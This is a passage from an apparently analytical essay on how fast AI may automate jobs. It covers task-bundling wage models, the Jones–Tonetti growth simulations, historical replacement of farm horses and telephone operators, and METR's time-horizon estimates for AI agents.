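| 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 50.5 | 0.50 |

Under partial automation, more machines make people relatively scarcer, so the wage almost quadruples and labour's share of output rises from 50% to 99%. Under full automation, an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine, so the wage stays at 0.50 and labour's share falls to 1%. If there were already ten machines per worker when machines became able to do the second sub-task, output would triple and the wage would fall by 70%.

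The wage falls abruptly only if machines abruptly become able to do the second sub-task. Suppose there are ten machines per worker and the machines gradually get better at that sub-task. Firms start using them for it when they are about 1% as productive as a person. The wage falls from 1.65 to 1.15 by the time they are 10% as productive, and to 0.69 when they are 50% as productive. In this version, firms can move machines between sub-tasks in any amount, so they don't have to wait until they can automate a whole bundle at once.

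Growiec illustrates the two regimes with photography. Kodak automated parts of its business for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen, lets users share pictures without any employee handling them. The comparison overstates the loss of work, since phone makers and network operators now do part of what Kodak and its suppliers did. But it shows that the growth of Kodak's workforce was a poor predictor of its future.

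The worker's value also rises and then falls in the three-task firm if a third machine of the same quality can do the last task. When *q* is below about 0.77, a firm with three machines and no worker would lose money. As *q* rises from 0.58 to 0.77, the most the firm could afford to pay the worker rises nearly eightfold, from 0.037 to 0.29. Above 0.77, the firm could run without the worker at no loss, so it will pay only for what the worker adds over a third machine. That amount falls as *q* rises, reaching 0.15, the rent of one machine, at *q* = 1.

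*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes the same limit for a whole economy. While people are a bottleneck, the value of an extra worker grows as fast as output. Once machines can do everything, that value equals the value of the computing resources the worker saves, however large the economy becomes.

Rising pay therefore doesn't prove that a worker is safe from replacement. It shows that the worker's remaining tasks are scarce now, but not how long machines will be unable to do them. Gans similarly qualifies the optimistic reading of his own model in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If full automation becomes credible, he writes, the effect on wages is "less predictable", because the worker contributes more but the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

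Pay can also rise for the workers who remain while the number of jobs falls. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new tool lets each of them make ten. If customers want hardly any more calculators, one worker is enough, but if lower prices attract enough new customers, the firm hires more workers. The outcome depends on demand, so it can't be predicted from any measure of what AI can do.

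Firms also have a stronger incentive to automate the last manual task. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. In one, 19 other tasks would still need the worker, so the firm would still pay the wage. In the other, the task is the only manual one left, so automating it saves the whole wage. A reader of the essay concluded that O-ring jobs will disappear with "extreme abruptness", since firms will wait until other companies have automated 19 of the 20 tasks and then pay to automate the twentieth.

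That prediction fits firms that gain nothing from partial automation. It fits the three-task firm less well, because the focus mechanism makes two machines worth having there long before a third is. Such firms adopt earlier, and observers can see the number of manual tasks shrink. The reader's point about incentives still holds for the final step. The closer a job is to full automation, the more a firm gains by automating the rest of it, so progress on the last task may be faster than progress on earlier tasks suggested.

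For this reason, Imas expects long-haul trucking to be at greater risk than management consulting. A consultant has seven or eight distinct tasks that depend on one another, while a truck driver has one central task. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living.

### Many firms, many thresholds

Even if every firm switches overnight, an industry may take years to switch because its firms differ. Suppose the three-task firms in an industry pay between 0.10 and 0.20 per machine, depending on their size and how easily machines fit into their buildings. The firms with the lowest costs switch when *q* reaches 0.49, and those with the highest switch when it reaches 0.66. If *q* rises by 0.05 a year, the last firms switch about three and a half years after the first. Industry statistics would therefore show gradual automation.

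Price changes spread the switch over a longer period. If the first firms to switch bid up the rent of machines from 0.15 to 0.20, the threshold for the others rises from 0.58 to 0.66, which delays them by about a year and a half at the same pace of progress. Firms can also adjust in smaller ways than the toy case allows. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that smooth technical change usually shifts tasks between jobs smoothly. Jobs are reorganised in discrete steps when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make it easy to separate tasks.

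Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the choices of many firms add up to the smooth kind of production function that Jones and other economists use for the whole economy. The total can therefore be smooth even if every firm changes abruptly.

The faster AI progresses, the less the differences between firms smooth the change. The time between the first switch and the last is the spread of the thresholds divided by the yearly rise in quality. If *q* rises by 0.20 a year instead of 0.05, the same industry completes the change in about ten months. If a single new model raises *q* from 0.45 to 0.70, every firm has a reason to switch at once, and the differences between them affect only how long installation takes. Many firms rent the same few AI models, so they are more exposed to such a shared jump than firms that each had to design their own machinery.

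Competition can shorten the interval as well. Firms that have automated can cut their prices, forcing the others to automate or close, even if they haven't reached the threshold at which they would otherwise have automated. *Workflows and Automation* adds that increasing the scale of automation can raise output more than proportionately if machines learn from experience across many jobs. Differences among firms are still a good reason to expect an industry to change more slowly than the firms in it, but how much more slowly has to be measured.

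### Two simulations of the whole economy

In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model of the US economy, a firm automates a task when capital becomes cheaper than labour. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds no productivity. The gain comes later, because the machines now doing the task improve faster than people do.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the past suggest that this gain is large. In US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. But if machines had kept improving without taking over any more tasks after 1950, they estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks left to people would have held back overall growth.

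The direction of the result is more certain than its size. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when each one was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". It puts the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The lost growth also depends on the elasticity of substitution, and ranges from 57% of the total at an elasticity of 0.1 to more than 100% at 0.5. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

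When Jones and Tonetti model the future, they let automation speed up research as well as production, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
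|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people at a task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not within 75 years | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

"Infinite income" means the equations have no finite solution after that date. A real economy would hit some limit that the model leaves out, so the result is best read as a period of extremely fast growth. Even in the fast case, this takes decades to arrive because the last weak links must be automated first. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both simulations eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

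*Data-Driven Automation (2026)* gives a reason to think that the last tasks left to people may eventually be automated. In its model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. When tasks are complementary, capital goes disproportionately to those with little data, which keeps them from falling ever further behind, and automation continues until production depends entirely on capital. This process would not automate a task that by its nature only a person can do, such as playing professional sport, which is one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades.

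The slow simulation lies close to a dividing line. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, which Jones and Tonetti measure by a number, Φ. When some human tasks always remain but their share shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if Φ is above one. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × *x*) / 3%,

where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. An *x* of 1.7% gives 0.98 and an *x* of 1.75% gives 1.00. Nobody can measure past automation that precisely, so the long-run fate of the slow simulation is effectively undetermined. The next few decades are less sensitive, since at values near one the acceleration takes a very long time.

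### Do the simulations assume that automation is slow?

These figures come from the version of 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. Other versions give different figures. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reported a simulation in which AI added only 4% to output by 2040 and no growth explosion became visible until the next century. In July, Bayesian Investor discussed a fastest scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. That figure evidently comes from a later revision, because the fastest scenario in the 29 March version has a different label and reaches slightly under 10%.

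Bayesian Investor thinks even 13% is far too low and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine". This objection has some merit, because both simulations base their initial rate of automation on history. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving those tasks takes about 41 years; at 4%, it takes about 17. The rate rises over time in the model, but the calibration doesn't account for the possibility that one technology becomes able to do most office work within a few years.

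Earlier automation alone would not be enough for 30% growth, though. If AI became infinitely productive over the next ten years at all cognitive work, which makes up a third of US output, annual growth over that decade would be less than two percentage points higher with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and about 13 points higher with an elasticity of 0.75. Both figures would be higher if the calculation included faster research and the extra machines that a richer economy would build. Even so, 30% growth would require robots to take over much of the physical work too, tasks to replace one another far more easily than Jones and Tonetti think, or research to speed up enormously.

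Much of the disagreement is therefore about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is hard to observe for changes this large. Autor points out that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek set it at one in their model, in which feedback from AI to research can make growth explode. An elasticity of one removes the bottlenecks by assumption, while Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 makes them severe. Coey also attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each group takes weak links.

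### Slow growth with sudden job losses

None of these growth forecasts shows how suddenly a particular kind of work could disappear. Suppose an occupation earns 1% of national income and AI becomes infinitely productive at it within a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by about 0.4%. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in an economy that grows by 2% a year, even though everyone in the occupation might have lost their job.

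Output can even fall slightly when a firm replaces its last worker. In the three-task firm, suppose the worker could earn 0.20 elsewhere and will leave if paid less. The firm replaces the worker when *q* reaches about 0.94, because a third machine is then the cheaper choice. Output drops from 0.89 to 0.84, since the machine does the last task a little worse than the worker. Full automation would therefore show up in the output figures as a small decline.

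Growth can also be fast without a collapse in the demand for labour. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In the middle case, where people always keep some tasks but fewer over time, labour's share of income still stays at nearly two thirds, because the remaining tasks become valuable enough to make up for their smaller number.

For the same reason, growth figures give little warning of full automation. In the slow simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. Growth is practically identical for the next 75 years, then explodes in the first future and fades in the second. To tell them apart sooner, an observer would have to check whether machines are getting better at the tasks people still do.

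## How quickly did earlier machines replace the workers and animals they matched?

Jones and Tonetti had to assume how fast future automation will happen, but there are records of how fast it happened in the past. *Horses* (2025), an essay based on a five-minute talk by Andy Jones, one of Anthropic's first researchers (not the economist Charles Jones), uses two historical cases to argue that steady progress ends in sudden replacement. Jones writes that engines improved by 20% every decade for two hundred years and that this made no difference to horses for the first 120. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of American horses disappeared. Chess computers likewise gained a steady 50 rating points a year, yet within ten years a grandmaster went from winning 90% of games against them to losing 90%.

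The horses took about twice as long to disappear as Jones says, and his chess figures imply at least fifteen years, not ten.

### Forty years of disappearing horses

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the farm tractor, reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules* show 11.6 million in 1945, 7.6 million in 1950, 4.1 million in 1954 and 2.9 million in 1959. The population fell by about 90% between 1918 and 1959. It could not have fallen that much between 1930 and 1950, because there would have had to be 76 million animals in 1930, nearly three times the all-time peak.

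Olmstead and Rhode also estimate how much pulling power animals and tractors supplied.

| Year | Animal power (million horsepower) | Tractor power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Animal power fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950, but the decline had started well before then. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, reports that the number of farm horses had fallen every year since the start of 1915, from 21.4 million to 9.3 million, or just under 3% a year. The number of mules kept growing until 1925, which hid part of the fall in the combined count. Horses and mules together declined by about 9% a year from 1945 to 1959. The fastest decline in the census figures, about 12% a year, came between 1950 and 1954,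 after Jones's two decades.

Horses in towns and mines may have disappeared much faster. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. That would be a sudden fall of 82% in the last five years. The 1925 figure is doubtful, though, because Time magazine reported at about the same date that the usual estimate for city horses was 1.8 million.

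Earlier improvements in transport had made work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* finds that total demand for horses held steady or grew with the use of canals, even though one horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Some observers in eighteenth-century England had expected canals to make many horses unnecessary, but cheaper transport increased the amount of cargo. As with the workers in the previous section, demand for horses could hold up as long as the new technology still required them.

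### What a tractor couldn't do

Tractors of the early 1920s could plough, harrow and drive a threshing machine by a belt, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing corn or cotton because they sat too low and their wheels crushed the plants. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) quotes a 1922 study which found that such a tractor could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. On a corn farm, the remaining operations took four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell one or two horses at most.

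This is a bottleneck of the kind described earlier, and it clearly affected where tractors spread. In the mid-1920s, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a high tractor with adjustable wheels that could work among row crops. Gross finds that from 1925 to 1930, tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940, the pattern reversed. The reversal holds when Gross accounts for farm size, local prices and credit conditions.

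However, the missing tasks don't explain most of the delay. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930. Only about a quarter of Midwestern farms had a tractor then, so most still wouldn't have had one.

Many farms kept horses even after tractors could do all of the animals' work. The bottlenecks had disappeared one by one. The Farmall could cultivate, a powered shaft let tractors drive the machines they towed, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. Yet about four fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules in 1940, and the country had 11.6 million of these animals in 1945. Some farmers were attached to their animals and let them grow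 old. In 1940, only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

Wages and tractor quality explain more of the timing. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* models farmers who choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year, with no delays from habit or lack of credit. Given actual wages, prices and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduces the slow spread of tractors well. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they were a reasonable choice while labour was cheap. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model produces about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. Without improvements in tractor quality, the shortfall is far larger.

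Economic historians disagree about whether falling horse prices slowed the adoption of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that horses stayed competitive because they became cheaper. The real price of a horse in 1925 was less than half that of 1915, and feed prices fell too. Cheaper horses helped delay tractors in the South, where dealers sent horses that California farmers had traded in. Manuelli and Seshadri find that fixing horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes tractor adoption, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse.

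Manuelli and Seshadri's model is limited here because it treats the services of horses and tractors as close substitutes, with an elasticity of about 5.5, so there is no task that only a horse can do. It can represent a tractor's new ability to cultivate corn only as an improvement in tractor quality. The model also makes horses disappear faster after 1940 than they really did. Together, the studies suggest that the tasks tractors couldn't yet do determined which farms could give up their horses in the 1920s and 1930s, while wages and better machines largely determined how quickly horses were replaced nationally, especially after 1940.

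### Horse breeders changed course early

Stallion registrations gave an early sign of the decline of horses. Several states required breeders to register their stallions, and Olmstead and Rhode collected the numbers for six important breeding states. Registrations peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level a decade earlier, although tractors still supplied only 40% of farm pulling power in 1930.

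Breeders responded to prices. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one. A permanent 10% fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the total stock by about 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power. Investment thus switched in roughly a decade, but replacing the stock of animals took four, since a horse born in 1918 could work into the late 1930s. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

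The Department of Agriculture saw the same figures but warned in the mid-1920s of a coming shortage of work animals, and Time reported that the department had advised farmers to breed more mares. In its 1931 yearbook, the department calculated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the stock. The calculation was right, but the department assumed that farmers would go on needing the animals.

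### One night in a small city, ninety years in the country

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. It did the central task of a telephone operator, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Strowger offered the technology to the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephones, but according to the Richmond Fed, Bell didn't reply. Its managers thought that no machine could match the flexibility and attention of operators.

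AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed at midnight on 4 June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why a rich company that made its own equipment took almost ninety years to automate one task.

The machine's own limitations caused part of the delay in the first thirty years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company concluded only around 1917 that machines could match operators in speed and accuracy and would save money in large cities.

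Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the tasks around the switchboard. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. A telephone number consisted of an exchange name and four digits, so AT&T printed letters next to the numerals on the dial to let callers enter the name. It also needed new telephones and directories, mechanics, regulators' consent to new prices, customers willing to do part of the operator's work, and sometimes new buildings.

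In their model, each of the firm's activities uses its own task and one shared task, such as switching. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2, and doing both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, also cuts it by β. If α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and the basic cost is 1, an all-manual activity costs 0.80. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, while automating both tasks lowers it to 0.50. The firm therefore does best to keep switching manual until it can automate the other tasks too. This is a historical counterpart to the bundled adoption in Gans and Goldfarb's theory.

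After 1919, the main obstacle to automatic telephone switching was the size of the market. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion, which made manual switching slow and expensive, while a town with 2,000 has about two million, which a few operators could handle. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had automated at least part of the service in 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, but in only 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones. Dial telephones made up 32% of the Bell System's total in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and converting the rest took another 38 years.

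In most small cities, everyone switched at once. Feigenbaum and Gross searched newspapers for the dates and compared census records from cities of up to 100,000 people that had and hadn't switched. The switch reduced the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. The remaining operators, who were older on average, handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

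A local switch to dial service was abrupt, but people knew it was coming. Newspapers announced the date, and customers had to receive dial telephones and directories and learn to use them beforehand. In the preceding months, telephone companies hired temporary operators whose jobs would end when the machines started.

Nationally, however, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 140,000 in 1920, as implied by census records, to nearly 190,000 in 1930, although almost a third of Bell's telephones had dials by then. Demand for calls grew so fast that the remaining manual exchanges, and the calls that still needed an operator, added more jobs than dial telephones eliminated.

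Telephone operators who lost their jobs did worse than the younger women who might later have become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced individual women through later censuses. Ten years after a city switched to dial service, its former operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid work or no longer working. Employment among later generations of young women didn't fall, because clerical and service jobs grew.

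AT&T may have been slow because it was a regulated monopoly, though regulators let it earn a return on capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines. State-owned telephone services elsewhere were about as slow. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate all its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

### Fifteen years of chess

Jones's chess example can be checked with the formula behind the rating scale, named after Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

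*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with an expected score of 90% leads by 382 Elo points, and one with an expected score of 10% trails by the same amount. To go from 10% to 90% against a grandmaster, computers therefore have to gain 763 points on the human, which takes 15.3 years at 50 points a year. After ten years they have gained 500, and the grandmaster still scores about 34%. Completing the reversal in ten years would require a gain of 76 points a year. Jones writes of *winning* 90% of games, which requires a larger lead if some of the other games are draws, so the reversal would take at least fifteen years at 50 points a year.

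Progress was nearly steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds only one notable jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. Adding 200 points for that jump would bring the ten-year gain to 700, still short of 763. The essay's starting point is also questionable, because it has grandmasters winning 90% of their games in 2000, when IBM's Deep Blue, admittedly a special-purpose machine, had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

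Whether chess progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that readers objected that a graph of steadily rising Elo ratings showed exponential improvement. The Elo formula gives them some support, because a gain of 50 points a year multiplies the ratio of the computer's expected score to the human's by 1.33 each year. If we plot expected scores instead, the same progress forms an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two sides are equal. That steepness can explain how quickly computers overtook humans without assuming that a missing task had held them back.

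Computers also have not replaced chess players. People still compete with one another and audiences still watch them, so a machine can match humans at a task without ending the demand for humans to do it.

### How sudden was "sudden"?

The table treats the replacement of horses as visible once their numbers start to fall, and the replacement of telephone operators as visible once the first automatic exchange opens. For the US, it uses AT&T's first automatic exchange.

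| Case | First working machine | Visible replacement | Near completion | Years to visible replacement | Years from then to near completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farm horses and mules | Steam tractor, about 1870 | 1918 | 1959 (89% gone) | about 48 | 41 |
| AT&T's manual exchanges | Strowger's switch, 1889 | 1919 | 1978 | 30 | 59 |
| British manual exchanges | 1889 | 1912 | 1976 | 23 | 64 |
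| Australian manual exchanges | 1889 | 1912 | 1991 | 23 | 79 |
| Local calls in one small US city | 1889 | Night of the switch | Same night | 30 or more | 0 |
| Chess | First published full-game program, 1951 | None; champion beaten in 1997 | None | 46, to the champion's defeat | About 15 for a 10% score to become 90% |

The first interval depends heavily on what counts as a working machine. Horse numbers began to fall in 1918, which was 218 years after Jones's first engines of 1700 but five years after the Bull of 1913, which Olmstead and Rhode call the first truly small and agile tractor. The second interval depends less on definitions, and it lasted decades for whole countries.

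Two cases chosen for a talk about sudden change can't show how common sudden change is. People remember that horses disappeared, but few remember the long period when farms kept both horses and tractors. The telephone case is biased the other way, because Feigenbaum and Gross chose it as a "cautionary tale" about delay. Larger samples are a better guide. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Measured by pulling power, the tractor took slightly more than 30 years. Even these samples leave out machines that never caught on, so they provide little evidence of how often a promising technology replaces anything.

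Some innovations spread much faster. Hybrid corn went from 10% to 90% adoption in 4 to 12 years, depending on the region. Farmers could plant the new seed without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross say vaccines and antibiotics also spread quickly because they fitted into existing practice. Across these cases, change in a country as a whole was slower where tasks were tied together, even though those ties made the change in each small city abrupt.

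In Jones's third example, which comes from his own work, the replacement took months. In 2024 he and a few colleagues at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. The new employees needed no equipment or training to ask Claude instead of a colleague, and the company didn't have to reorganize. Answering questions was also only part of Jones's job.

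## Are AI agents improving in jumps or across the board?

Within six months, Claude took over most of the questions that Andy Jones used to answer, but one office is too small a sample to show whether AI usually improves that fast at a kind of work. Two large data sets differ on how much the length of a task matters. METR tests AI agents (systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps), mostly on software tasks, and finds that their success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. The research group MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers to thousands of ordinary work tasks and found that length made little difference.

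In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) explain that how AI agents improve depends on how steeply their success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a slightly better model may go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. They call this a crashing wave. If it falls slowly, the same improvement raises the success rate a little at every length, which they call a rising tide.

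### How METR estimates a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the set of 228 tasks that METR used for most of 2026. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays specialists to attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

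AI agents then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and relates the chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₁₀ *t*.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and 1.39 at 80%. The agent's ability determines *a*, and *b* is the fall in log-odds when a task gets ten times longer. METR counts in doublings of length, but tenfold steps make the comparison with MIT's results easier. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, so its logarithm is *a*/*b*. The logarithm of the 80% horizon is (*a* − 1.39)/*b*. The curve has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with the logarithm of task length in place of the opponent's rating.

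METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, so *b* is about 1.9. The curve gives GPT-5 a 13% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, or about 23 hours.

The 80% horizon is read off a fitted curve, not measured independently. METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the method's limits that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon may fall even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

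### From two hours to a working week

In January 2026 METR revised its task set because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. It added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The revised estimates gave the 131-day doubling time mentioned earlier, or about sevenfold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

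The acceleration was already visible in August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for November 2026, citing The Information.

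| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at the limit of reliable measurement, 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the method. Doubling that figure every 131 days gives about 33 hours after one year. A working week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra is close to the trend. METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but nothing in the series suggests that the horizon jumped in 2026.

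Even forecasters who know the trend well can be wrong by a factor of two within a year without any break in it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had placed her median only a little above the long-run trend because nobody could be sure that the faster recent rate would last. That trend, a doubling every seven months, would have taken the horizon from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 50 minutes to about 16 hours in a year, half of what the faster rate gives.

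### When the tasks run out

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. Few of the remaining ones were very long, and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the revised set as nearly saturated.

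Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task set. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could no longer use these tasks to distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. It published estimates from new tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. At the recent pace, the horizon more than doubles in that time. If progress had jumped in those months, the best-known measure of it would not have shown this.

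Earlier estimates were also fragile because they relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered for the leading models. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of these tasks were hacking puzzles or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to do, so a longer horizon may partly reflect that training.

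Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

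The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the measured horizon can jump even when ability improves steadily. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that sets of longer tasks may contain other flat or steep stretches.

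Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this unevenness to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Progress on METR's tasks has therefore been steady over time but uneven across kinds of work.

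### Sixty thousand ratings from experienced workers

Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 select the tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. They ended up with 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours. Five of 41 language models answered each example.

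People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

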